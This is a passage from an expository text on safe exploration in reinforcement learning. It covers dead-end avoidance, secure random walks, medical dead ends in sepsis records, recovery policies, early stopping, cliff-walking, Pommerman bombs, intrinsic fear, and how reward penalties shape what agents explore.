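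$$q_e(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_e)\,q_e(s,a) + \alpha_e\big[\,r_e + \max_b q_e(s',b)\,\big],$$

where $r_e$ is the new reward, $\alpha_e$ is a learning rate, and the maximum counts as zero if $s'$ is an undesired terminal state.

Once the agent has learned these values exactly, $-q_e(s,a)$ is the probability of a bad ending if it takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The method leaves out the discount so that a dead end has the value −1 however many steps remain before the bad ending. With a discount, a dead end would look safer the longer it took to end.

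The agent then keeps the probability of each action at or below a cap:

$$\eta(s,a) \le 1 + q_e(s,a).$$

If $a$ leads to a dead end with probability at least $1-\lambda$, then $q_e(s,a)$ is at most $-(1-\lambda)$, because each dead-end outcome has the value −1 and no other outcome has a value above 0. The cap is therefore at most $\lambda$, as the condition requires. The agent can apply the cap without knowing these probabilities.

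Actions that are certain to lead to a dead end have the value −1. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri show that there is a gap between this value and the values of all other actions from states that are not dead ends, and that the gap does not depend on how long the dead-end trajectories are. This allows a stricter rule, because a suitable threshold can exclude every action that is certain to lead to a dead end and leave all other actions available.

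The simplest secure policy is the secure random walk. It gives each action a probability in proportion to its cap:

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1+q_e(s,a)}{\sum_b \big(1+q_e(s,b)\big)}.$$

If every action has value −1, the agent picks among them uniformly. All values start at zero, so the agent begins with the uniform random policy and avoids an action only after seeing evidence against it.

On the ledge behind Door B, with $\alpha_e = 0.5$, the first fall in a cell lowers the value of the wrong action to −0.5. That action's cap is then 0.5, while the cap for advancing is still 1, so on its next visit to the cell the agent falls with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

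| Falls so far in each cell | Chance of falling at a cell | Chance of crossing the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 6% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 41% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 62% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 88% |

With a learning rate of 1, one fall per cell is enough, and the agent crosses every time after at most four falls. The table also shows that the agent is not secure from the start. A secure policy would never choose the wrong action, because it always leads to a fall. The agent can still choose it early on because the guarantee applies to the exact values, and the agent's early estimates are too lenient.

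Ordinary Q-learning also learns quickly from falls on this ledge. The second table matters more when a fall gives no penalty or the penalty arrives after a long delay. The secure walk can learn from such falls because it has its own undiscounted penalty.

The condition is also impossible to satisfy in some states. If an agent has two actions and each leads to a dead end 80 per cent of the time, the caps limit each action's probability to 0.2. The probabilities must sum to 1, so no policy is secure there. The secure random walk chooses actions in proportion to their caps, so it takes each with probability 0.5 and breaks the condition. In a deterministic environment, this problem arises only inside dead ends, where the choice of action no longer matters.

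### The bridge game

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the method in a game designed to produce the bridge effect. The agent has to cross a straight bridge. Any step off the bridge puts the agent on a dead-end trajectory of random length.

They trained ordinary Q-learners on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15 with three exploration rules: epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$; Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates; and a count-based rule that favours actions the agent has rarely tried. They report that conventional learners may need millions of episodes with any of these rules. They trained the secure random walk on bridges of length 11, 15, 20 and 25, and at length 25 it learned to cross in fewer than 3,000 episodes.

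These figures fit what we would expect from counting falls. With only two actions per cell, a random agent would cross a 25-cell bridge about once in 33 million attempts. A secure agent has to learn which actions are bad in each cell, so the number of falls it needs grows roughly in proportion to the bridge's length. Three thousand episodes would give it 120 episodes per cell.

The failure of the count-based rule is less obvious, since such rules are meant to help an agent explore. One likely reason is that a dead end can contain many unfamiliar states. The rule rewards the agent for trying new things, so the agent has a reason to step off the bridge until it has tried everything below.

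Another test at length 11 mixed the secure walk with greedy actions, those with the highest ordinary Q-value. The share of secure exploration ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, and the agent learned fastest at 100 per cent. Before the first reward, the ordinary Q-values do not favour any safe action over another, so greedy moves probably just brought back the falls that the secure walk avoided.

The inventors ran the comparison themselves, in a game built to suit their method, and their figures for the ordinary learners vary from "millions" to "tens of millions". They also describe the ordinary learners as slower at length 13 than at length 15, which is probably a mistake. Still, the gap between thousands and millions is far too large for these problems to explain.

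Fatemi and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and also compared the secure random walk with standard benchmarks in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Security addresses only part of that game's difficulty, because an agent that has learned not to fall or touch the skull must still travel a long way with no reward to guide it. Suppose the cells of a bridge have a backward action as well as a forward one. An agent that has learned to avoid every fall still moves back and forth at random, and it needs about 650 moves to advance 25 cells. This is much faster than exponential time, but no faster than crossing an ordinary corridor.

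Other approaches had already made progress on the distance problem. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) lists scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* that rose from 6,600 points in 2016 to 14,000 by 2018 and 2019. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri point out that an agent can combine security with other exploration methods. Security's cap on dangerous actions might be especially useful alongside a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because the bonus can otherwise draw an agent into a dead end.

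### The cost of learning where the dead ends are

An agent can discover a dead end only by entering it. It often has to enter many times because the update for $q_e$ uses the highest action value in the next state. A single untried action there keeps that maximum at zero, as if the action might still lead out of the dead end.

Suppose a fall passes through five states, with two useless actions in each. With a learning rate of 1, the agent has to try both actions in the last state, then both in the state before it, and so on back to the first. The estimate for the step off the bridge changes only on the eleventh fall. Eleven falls take little computing time in a simulator, but a real robot could need eleven repairs. If the environment does not restart after a failure, the agent cannot try again.

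The method also needs a signal when the agent reaches an undesired terminal state. "Game over" is easy to recognise, but the ending behind Door A is not. If a designer marked that ending as undesired, the secure walk would learn to avoid Door A after six visits with a learning rate of 1. But the designer would have to know that a better reward exists, which is what the agent is supposed to find out. Without the mark, $q_e$ stays at zero all along the passage, and the secure walk enters Door A as often as before.

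### Dead ends in patient records

When failures are too harmful to repeat, an agent can learn from past ones. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied this idea to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a medical dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their system learns from hospital records which treatments to avoid, without exploring or treating anyone itself.

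The records covered 19,611 intensive care patients, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 44 measurements per step and 25 possible treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 75 per cent of the patients for training and reported results on a separate 20 per cent.

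They trained two value networks without a discount. The first uses the same reward as secure exploration, −1 for death and 0 otherwise. The second gives +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so its value is the patient's highest remaining chance of recovery. In a true dead end, the first value would be −1 and the second 0. The second network serves as a check on the first because both learn from limited data.

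The first test of this approach used a small artificial maze, where an agent could enter a dead-end area and wander there for a random time before reaching a "death gate". Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated the dead ends from nearly all other states, although training was not quite complete.

The thresholds for patients were much looser. The system raised a red flag at −0.25 on the first network and 0.75 on the second, and a yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. It judged a patient's condition by the median value across the 25 treatments rather than the best value, because the estimate for a rarely used treatment could be badly wrong.

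At the red threshold, the system flagged as harmful more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It identified 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Of those who died, 5 per cent had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours in the records and 13.9 per cent had one throughout their last eight, but 89.3 per cent had no flag in their first eight hours of care.

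Even with low false positive rates, a large share of the flags can be wrong, because far more patients survived than died. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 48-hour rates applied to all of them, the system would have flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. By definition, the five who survived could not have been in a dead end.

A red flag is also much weaker than the formal definition of a dead end. Even if the network's estimates were exact, a value of −0.25 would mean only a 25 per cent chance of death under the safest later treatment. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to treat red flags as exact mathematical dead ends. In the data, "death" is the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, and sometimes this came after the patient had asked for treatment to stop. Such a patient may still have had treatments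 left that could have worked.

The researchers then examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag, 74 of whom died. The values for patients who died and those who survived were similar before the flag and diverged after it. Values began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, when treatment also increased sharply, and the network rated other available treatments as safer. Some treatments may have pushed patients towards a dead end, but doctors also give more treatment when a patient is getting worse, and the two explanations are hard to separate using records alone. The researchers list cause and effect as a question for further work, and they did not test the system on data from another hospital.

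### Avoidance with a recovery policy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, used recorded failures to protect an agent while it explores. Their system has a task policy trained to earn reward and a recovery policy trained only to stay safe. A separate network estimates the danger of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the recovery policy takes over for that step.

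An earlier method, Recovery RL, used the same arrangement but judged danger by what would happen if the task policy carried on. This makes the agent too cautious early in training. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous and never practises on them. If an expert is ready to take the wheel, the learner only has to avoid dead ends, which are situations the expert could not recover from. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge danger by how well the recovery policy would do.

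They also prove that the right danger threshold keeps the agent out of every dead end. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the danger estimates are exact and that failure comes within $H$ steps of entering a dead end. A failure counts as 1, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The danger of a state is 0 if the recovery policy can avoid failure and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ if it cannot. An action that leads to a dead end therefore has a danger of at least $\gamma^H$, so the agent avoids dead ends if it rejects every action at or above that level. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, the threshold is about 0.35.

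Zhang and colleagues tested the system on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Any violation ended the episode. They compared the system with SAC, a standard method that ignores safety. The table shows the average return after training, with the number of violations during training in brackets.

| Task | SAC | Recovery RL | Dead-end avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
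| PointGoal1 | 12.6 (12,375) | 1.2 (408) | 14.1 (236) |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 (14,850) | 1.8 (1,006) | 15.4 (786) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 (31,450) | 7.0 (546) | 7.0 (706) |

In the first two tasks, the new method committed about 95 per cent fewer violations than SAC, or better, and earned a similar return. Recovery RL was also fairly safe, but it intervened so often that the agent learned little about the task. In DoggoGoal1, which has the most complex robot, the new method earned less than half of SAC's return. Zhang and colleagues explain that the interventions made this environment harder to explore, which slowed learning.

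The violation counts exclude the failures in the data used to pretrain the recovery policy. That policy learned from two million recorded moves before the agent began training on the task. Half came from an earlier SAC run and half from random actions, which Zhang and colleagues included because the failures in the SAC data were too similar. The agent avoided most dead ends during its own training because the recovery policy had already learned from many earlier failures.

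### Stopping an episode early

A method that needs no failure signals could also deal with blind alleys and other poor regions that no one has labelled. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), in *The Courage to Stop*. To save time, the agent ends an episode and starts again if the episode looks unpromising and the agent has seen similar ones before.

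At step $i$ of an episode, the agent compares its current Q-value with the median Q-value at the same step in recent episodes, $\epsilon_i$. It also measures how strongly the current experience would change its value network. A large change suggests an unfamiliar situation with something left to learn. The weight $\omega_i$ is the median size of this change in recent episodes divided by its current size. When $\epsilon_i$ is zero or positive, the agent stops if

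$$\hat{Q}_i < \omega_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

An unfamiliar situation makes $\omega_i$ small, which lowers the threshold and lets the episode continue. When the median is negative, the agent divides by the weight instead of multiplying, to get the same effect. An agent that restarts with the same policy may return to the same place, so LEAST also adds more randomness to its actions when it often stops early.

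Liu and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in three mazes with the same layout but different lengths. Each maze had long branches where an agent could waste most of an episode. They trained SAC agents for a million steps with and without early stopping and averaged the results over five runs. As the mazes got longer, the ordinary agent's score dropped to about 60 out of 100 and stayed there, while the agent with early stopping kept nearly the same score. The agent with early stopping also stored fewer low-value experiences with little left to learn from them, so more of its training data was useful.

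An agent with enough time could turn round in these branches, so they are not strictly dead ends. Early stopping helps because the agent would otherwise spend the rest of the episode there. It would have a similar benefit in a true dead end, where it would cut the trajectory short. However, early stopping requires an environment that can be restarted at any moment, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

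The rule could make an exploration trap worse in the three-door world. Suppose an agent with a table of values has come to prefer Door A. Most of its recent episodes went through that door, so the median value at each step is positive. If a random choice now sends it towards Door C, its estimate there is still zero, which is below any positive threshold, whatever the weight, so the agent stops before it has explored the corridor. The extra randomness would probably not help much, because only about 7 per cent of the agent's episodes go through the other two doors and early stops would be rare. Liu and colleagues switch the rule on only after a set point in training, which gives the agent some time to find a better reward. If it has not found one by then, early stopping cuts off the few remaining visits that could have corrected its preference.

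## Risky regions

A risky region, such as the ledge behind Door B, has a good way through, so an agent that avoids it may miss the best reward available, whereas avoiding a true dead end loses nothing. To choose well, the agent needs to know how dangerous the region is, which depends partly on how the agent will behave once inside.

### Two kinds of danger

On the ledge as described so far, all the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. A perfect agent never falls, and Door B is worth 0.96 to it. Now suppose a wind blows the agent off 5 per cent of the time in each cell, whatever move it chooses. A perfect agent then gets across only 81 per cent of the time, and the value of Door B drops to 0.60.

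An agent on the original, windless ledge may know the right move in every cell but still explore with the epsilon-greedy rule at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With two actions per cell, it picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time. It therefore falls exactly as often as the perfect player in the wind, and Door B is again worth 0.60. This agent can remove the danger by setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, but the player in the wind cannot remove it by learning.

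The wind remains dangerous even under the best policy, while the slips are dangerous only because the agent still acts at random. Most real tasks contain both kinds of danger. A walking robot can fall on wet stairs however well it walks, and it falls much more often while learning. Any method that learns from outcomes will take the wind into account, because the wind affects what happens after each move, but methods differ in whether they also count the agent's own random steps.

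### The cliff-walking task

Q-learning leaves those steps out, because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there. This makes it an off-policy method, one that learns the value of a different policy from the one the agent follows. Sarsa, an on-policy method, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action $b$ that the agent actually takes next, random or not:

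$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The name comes from the sequence that the update needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two methods on a small task in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent moves on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest safe route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves and gives a return of −13.

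Both agents explore with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and have four actions, so they take each wrong action 2.5 per cent of the time. Ten cells along the edge have the cliff directly below them, and a step to the right from the start also leads off the cliff. An agent on the shortest route therefore falls on about a quarter of its attempts, and its average return is about −50 rather than −13. Walking one row higher takes only two more moves. A single random step from that row cannot cause a fall, and the average return improves to about −20.

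Q-learning learns the route along the edge. Its estimate for that route approaches −13 however often the agent falls, so the agent keeps taking it and falling. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. Sutton and Barto add that if $\varepsilon$ gradually shrinks to zero, both methods eventually learn the shortest route.

Q-learning estimates the value of a route for an agent that has stopped exploring, while Sarsa estimates it for one that still explores. Both estimates are correct for their own purpose, but each is misleading when used for the other. If the agent will eventually run without random steps, Sarsa with a fixed $\varepsilon$ leads it to avoid the better route because exploration makes that route risky. If every fall during training damages a real machine, Q-learning's failure to account for random steps is the more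 serious problem.

### Door B under both methods

The same comparison applies to the three doors. The table shows the value of each door for an agent that knows the right action in every state but sometimes takes a random one because it explores epsilon-greedily.

| $\varepsilon$ | Door A | Door B | Door C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
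| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

Slips barely affect the corridor behind Door C, where the agent can recover from a backward step, but they quickly reduce the value of the ledge behind Door B. The ledge is the best choice only while $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.5 per cent. Above about 24 per cent, it is worth less than the dead end behind Door A. Door B is worth 1/16 − 15/16, or −0.875, before discounting to an agent that acts entirely at random.

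A Q-learner's estimate for Door B approaches 0.96 in every row of the table, as long as the agent keeps visiting it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a fully trained Q-learner prefers Door B and falls on nearly one crossing in five. It averages 0.60 per visit, whereas Door C would give it 0.89.

Those are the values at the end of learning. An exploration trap forms near the beginning, when the estimates are still close to zero and the two kinds of method respond very differently to the same penalty.

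Suppose the agents have a learning rate of 0.5 and explore with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A Q-learner that falls from a cell of the ledge avoids the same move next time, so the penalty helps it move along the ledge. The penalty never lowers its estimate for Door B, because the update uses only the highest estimate in the cell, and the move it has not tried is still at zero.

An on-policy learner can pass the penalty back to the door. A Monte Carlo method shows this most clearly, because it updates its estimate for each move using the whole return that followed. The agent has a 15/16 chance of falling on its first visit to Door B, and a fall lowers the door's estimate to about −0.5. The other doors have estimates of zero or more, so from then on the agent enters Door B only when it picks that door at random.

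The penalty can also mislead this agent on the ledge itself. If the agent advances from the first cell and then falls from the second, the method lowers the estimates for both moves. The next time the agent stands in the first cell, advancing looks worse than falling, because it has not yet tried falling there and the estimate for that move is still zero.

Sarsa passes the penalty back more slowly, because it updates the door's estimate using only the move the agent makes next. But a very small negative estimate is enough to turn the agent away. With Expected Sarsa, a variant that averages over all the moves the agent might make next, the estimate for Door B is about −0.012 after one fall from the first cell and one more visit. Door C, which the agent has never explored, is still at zero and so looks better.

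In both cases the agent stops trying the ledge before it has had enough practice to cross it more safely. Its low estimate of Door B's value was accurate when it formed, since the agent fell most of the time. The estimate becomes a trap because the agent no longer collects the experience that would change it.

### Bombs in Pommerman

Researchers have found this pattern in Pommerman, a test environment based on the video game *Bomberman*. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board with walls and blocks of wood. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still or place a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later, destroying wood and killing any agent in its path, including the one that placed it. Bombs are the only way to clear wood or kill an opponent, so an agent needs them to win by its own efforts.

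Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how often a randomly acting agent dies from its own bomb. After placing the bomb, the agent has nine moves left, with five possible actions for each, so there are $5^9$ (1,953,125) possible sequences. They counted the sequences that leave the agent clear of the flames when nothing else on the board moves.

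| Layout | Chance of dying from one's own bomb |
|---|---|
| Centre of an empty board (best case) | 16% |
| Corner of a typical opening board | 38–46% |
| Long corridor with wood on both sides (worst case) | All but one of 1,953,125 sequences are fatal |

The best case never occurs in a real game. In the worst case, the agent has to make the right move nine times in a row, much like an agent on a nine-cell ledge with five actions per cell.

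An agent often needs several bombs to reach its opponents. If each kills it with probability $x$, the chance that it dies before it has survived $k$ bombs is

$$1-(1-x)^k.$$

With $x = 0.4$ and eight bombs, a number Gao and colleagues describe as fairly common, the agent survives less than 2 per cent of the time. Even in the best case, $x = 0.16$, it would survive only about a quarter of the time. Surviving earns no reward in itself, because the game's rules give a reward only at the end.

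In Pommerman, most of the danger in placing a bomb comes from what the agent does next. A player who knows how the bombs work can usually place one and walk away. But researchers had noticed that placing bombs correlates strongly with losing, and this holds for an agent that still acts at random. An on-policy learner is therefore correct to lower its value estimate for placing a bomb, because that estimate is based on its current behaviour. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* that standard methods commonly settle on never placing a bomb.

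Opponents in the game often blow themselves up, so an agent that hides in a corner may be rewarded for winning without having done anything useful. Gao and colleagues call such rewards deceptive because they reinforce actions that did not cause the win.

To remove that complication, Gao and colleagues trained agents against opponents that never moved. They used PPO, an on-policy method, and added small intermediate rewards, including 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood and 0.5 for killing an opponent. The agents never won a game in 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, which took five days.

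Other agents trained with the same method plus a filter that removed suicidal moves, meaning those that would leave the agent too little time to reach safety before an explosion. These agents trained only against stationary opponents and learned to win. They then played against SimpleAgent, a hand-written program supplied with the game. In three sets of 100 games against three copies of SimpleAgent, one agent won 40 to 43 games per set, whereas a player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25. A team of two won 65 to 76 games per set against a team of two SimpleAgents.

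The agent never won without the filter and won regularly with it, which is good evidence that self-inflicted deaths were the main obstacle. It is still unclear whether an off-policy method would have learned to win without the filter. Q-learning can keep the value estimate for placing a bomb from falling too far, but it still has to discover a safe escape, and random moves almost never find one in a corridor.

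The filter also relies on rules that a learning agent usually doesn't have, namely when bombs explode and how their blasts spread, whereas secure exploration has to learn from experience which moves are fatal. Kartal and colleagues instead had a planning program play some of the training games. The program looks a short way ahead by simulating possible moves, and the learning agent partly imitates its choices. On a smaller, two-player version of the game, their agents learned faster and reached better policies than agents without the planner. This approach also requires prior knowledge, because the planner needs a simulator of the game.

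### A small penalty in MysteryPath

In Pommerman, the penalty for a mistake is losing the game. In the MysteryPath experiment described earlier, a much smaller penalty had a similar effect. The agent lost 1/128 for each step off the invisible path and earned 1 for reaching the goal, so one success would offset 128 mistakes.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, agents learned with PPO, and each network design was trained ten times. Even without the penalty, the five designs with memory succeeded in only 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes, and a design without memory succeeded in 6 per cent. With the penalty, all of them kept to safe cells and their success rate fell to 0.00.

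The size of the penalty relative to the goal hardly mattered, because an agent that has rarely or never reached the goal has little evidence that the goal is worth anything. It compares a small loss with zero, the same comparison that led Expected Sarsa to avoid Door B at −0.012.

The agents' errors in predicting their own returns also fell almost to zero. An agent that never leaves familiar cells gets the return it predicts, so it has no prediction error to make it change its behavior. Accurate predictions can therefore be a sign of lock-in.

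In a related test, the experimenters gave the agent a reward of less than 0.001 each time it re-entered a familiar cell. This also left the best policy unchanged, but success in the designs with memory fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. The reward did nearly as much harm as a slight penalty for leaving familiar cells.

The two bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states ended the paralysis, but how well the agents then performed depended on their memory.

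| Network design | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with either bonus | No penalty, with either bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.17–0.19 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.30–0.34 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.59–0.63 |

With a bonus, every design in the table performed nearly as well with the penalty as without it. The first three designs explored again but could not retain enough of the path to benefit much.

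The penalty caused no such collapse in MemoryS13, where every move incurred it. This suggests that a penalty for exploring is most harmful when the agent can avoid it by doing nothing useful. Both tasks used the same on-policy method, so the experiment cannot show how much of the collapse is specific to on-policy learning. *Reward Structure* leaves off-policy learners to future work.

### How an agent can come to prefer danger

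An agent can also make the opposite mistake and prefer a region that is worse than it looks, for example because harm there is rare. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 0.01 per trip but causes an accident with a reward of −20 once in a thousand trips. On average, the shortcut loses about 0.01 per trip. But after 100 trips, about 90 per cent of agents have not had an accident, so they all estimate that the shortcut is worth taking. Both on-policy and off-policy methods make this mistake, because neither can learn from an accident that has not happened.

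Harm can also come so late that, after discounting, a small immediate reward outweighs it. An agent that chooses the reward may already have accurate estimates. More experience would then not change its choice, so this is a problem with the objective rather than an exploration trap.

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger can also return to it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in DQN in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on safe states can alter its estimates for dangerous ones, whereas a table keeps its entry for a dangerous move until the agent tries that move again. As the agent gets better at avoiding an accident, accidents become rarer in its training data. Eventually the network's estimates no longer reflect how bad the accident was, and the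 agent may return to the danger. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

Lock-in also contributes here. An agent that stops visiting the ledge early never learns how good the ledge can be, and an agent that uses a neural network can forget how bad a dangerous place is after it stops going there. In both cases the agent's preferences determine which experience it collects, and the missing experience leads to a wrong estimate.

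Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward for each turn equals the player's position, but if the player moves past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when the player is below a certain height and left when it is above that height. DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it switched to moving right everywhere and repeatedly went off the edge.

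A risky region is harder to avoid when the reward rises all the way to its edge. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves. The best shave is right next to an injury, and the ordinary feedback doesn't mark the boundary. They found a similar problem in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. DQN kept dropping the pole or running off the screen, and its accident rate levelled off above zero.

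### Intrinsic fear

One remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts danger. After each accident, the agent saves the last few states before it in a store of dangerous states. It saves states further from an accident in a store of safe ones. The second network trains on equal numbers from each store and outputs $F(s)$, an estimate of the probability that state $s$ will soon lead to an accident. Because the dangerous states stay in their store, they remain half of this network's training data even after accidents become rare.

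The agent then subtracts a penalty from the target that it uses to train its Q-values:

$$y = r + \max_b Q(s',b) - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the fear radius is the number of states before an accident that count as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40 in Adventure Seeker, and a radius of 20 in Cart-Pole. They increased the penalty gradually at the start of training.

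The radius has to be large enough to give the agent time to change course. With a radius of 5 in Cart-Pole, some runs lasted for millions of steps and others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the network detected danger only in the last five moves, which was too late because those states were already dead ends where the pole was certain to fall. In the good runs, the network often produced intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent a gentler and earlier warning.

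In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Lipton and colleagues tried training DQN more often on the accidents, but this did no better than ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the zone around an accident as well as the accident.

Results on three Atari games were less uniform. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary DQN had not scored after a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In *Seaquest*, intrinsic fear raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. Intrinsic fear is one term in the agent's objective, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

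If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\delta$ of its time in the danger zone, the method guarantees that the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\delta$. The bound is useful only when $\lambda\delta$ is small. The average reward cannot exceed 1, so with $\lambda = 40$ the bound is uninformative once the best policy spends more than 2.5 per cent of its time in the danger zone.

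This assumption excludes regions where the best route passes close to danger. On the ledge behind Door B, every cell is one move from a fall, and the best policy goes through all four. Suppose the second network outputs a danger of 0.5 for each cell and the fear factor is 0.5, the value used for the Atari games. The agent then receives four penalties of 0.25 on the way to a reward of 1, which cancel practically all of the reward's value. A Q-learner that would have crossed the ledge without intrinsic fear would now have no reason to enter it. The method works best when a good policy can keep well away from danger.

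Later criticism has focused on the name more than the method. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list "fear", Lipton's own choice of word, among technical terms that carry everyday associations no one has argued for. The agent has a network that predicts accidents and a penalty term, and the experiments don't test whether the agent feels anything.

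### When a penalty for harm helps

Designers often respond to a dangerous agent by penalising harm, and then by increasing the penalty if the harm continues. The Door B example shows why a larger penalty may not help. Let $P$ be the penalty for a fall. For an agent that knows the way but explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Door B is worth about

$$0.78 - 0.18P.$$

At $P = 1$, this gives the earlier value of 0.60. At $P = 5$, it gives −0.12, so an on-policy learner does better to stay out. A Q-learner values the door at 0.96 whatever the penalty, so it keeps crossing and falls just as often. The larger penalty doesn't make either agent slip less on the ledge, because the exploration rule fixes how often they slip. An agent that could adjust its own randomness might act less randomly there when the penalty is larger.

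An agent can forget to avoid a risky region even when the penalty for entering it is very large. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) penalized an agent playing the video game *Pong* for entering a forbidden zone. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, but the agent's rate of entry did not fall to zero. They attribute this to forgetting, because the agent tried to enter the zone much less often when they stopped the network from learning.

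The timing of a penalty may matter more than its size. The Go-Explore paper uses the example of a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. Suppose its designer rewards it for each survivor it finds and penalises it for damage. At first the robot bumps into things constantly and almost never finds anyone, so nearly every search scores below the zero it would get for standing still. The robot may then learn to stop searching before it has found its first survivor, even though the reward for one survivor would far outweigh the penalties for all the bumps.

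A penalty on each step can have a similar effect when the agent can end the task itself. In object navigation, an agent has to find an object such as a chair in an unfamiliar building and then declare that it has finished. Suppose finding the chair gives a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and an untrained agent that searches for 500 steps succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Searching has an expected return of almost −5, while quitting on the first step has a return of −0.01, so the agent has a strong incentive to quit early.

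Removing the penalty is inadequate if the harm is real, because a search robot with no penalty for damage may wreck itself or injure the people it is looking for. The penalty works well when the agent can tell which move caused the harm and has already found a reward that makes the region worth entering, but badly when the agent has found no such reward and can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

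This suggests keeping the penalty but changing how the agent explores. The Pommerman filter let agents practise with bombs without dying from most of their mistakes, and the bonuses in MysteryPath gave agents a reason to leave the safe cells while the penalty still applied. A designer could also introduce the penalty gradually, as Lipton and colleagues did with the fear factor, so that the agent has time to find the reward first. This is practical mainly in simulation, where early accidents do little harm.

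## Slow backward propagation of reward

One-step updates carry the value of a reward back only one state per visit. According to the second premise, this delay helps determine which region the agent comes to prefer. In simple cases, we can calculate the delay exactly.

### One state per visit

Suppose a route has no branches and ends in a reward of 1. Let state $d$ be the state $d$ moves from the reward, so the last move starts in state 1. All estimates begin at zero, and the agent walks the whole route $k$ times with a constant learning rate $\alpha$.

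The agent passes state $d$ before it reaches state $d-1$. When it updates state $d$, the estimate ahead is therefore still the one from the previous traversal:

$$Q_k(d) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{k-1}(d) + \alpha\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(d-1)$$

In state 1 the agent uses the reward itself as its target.

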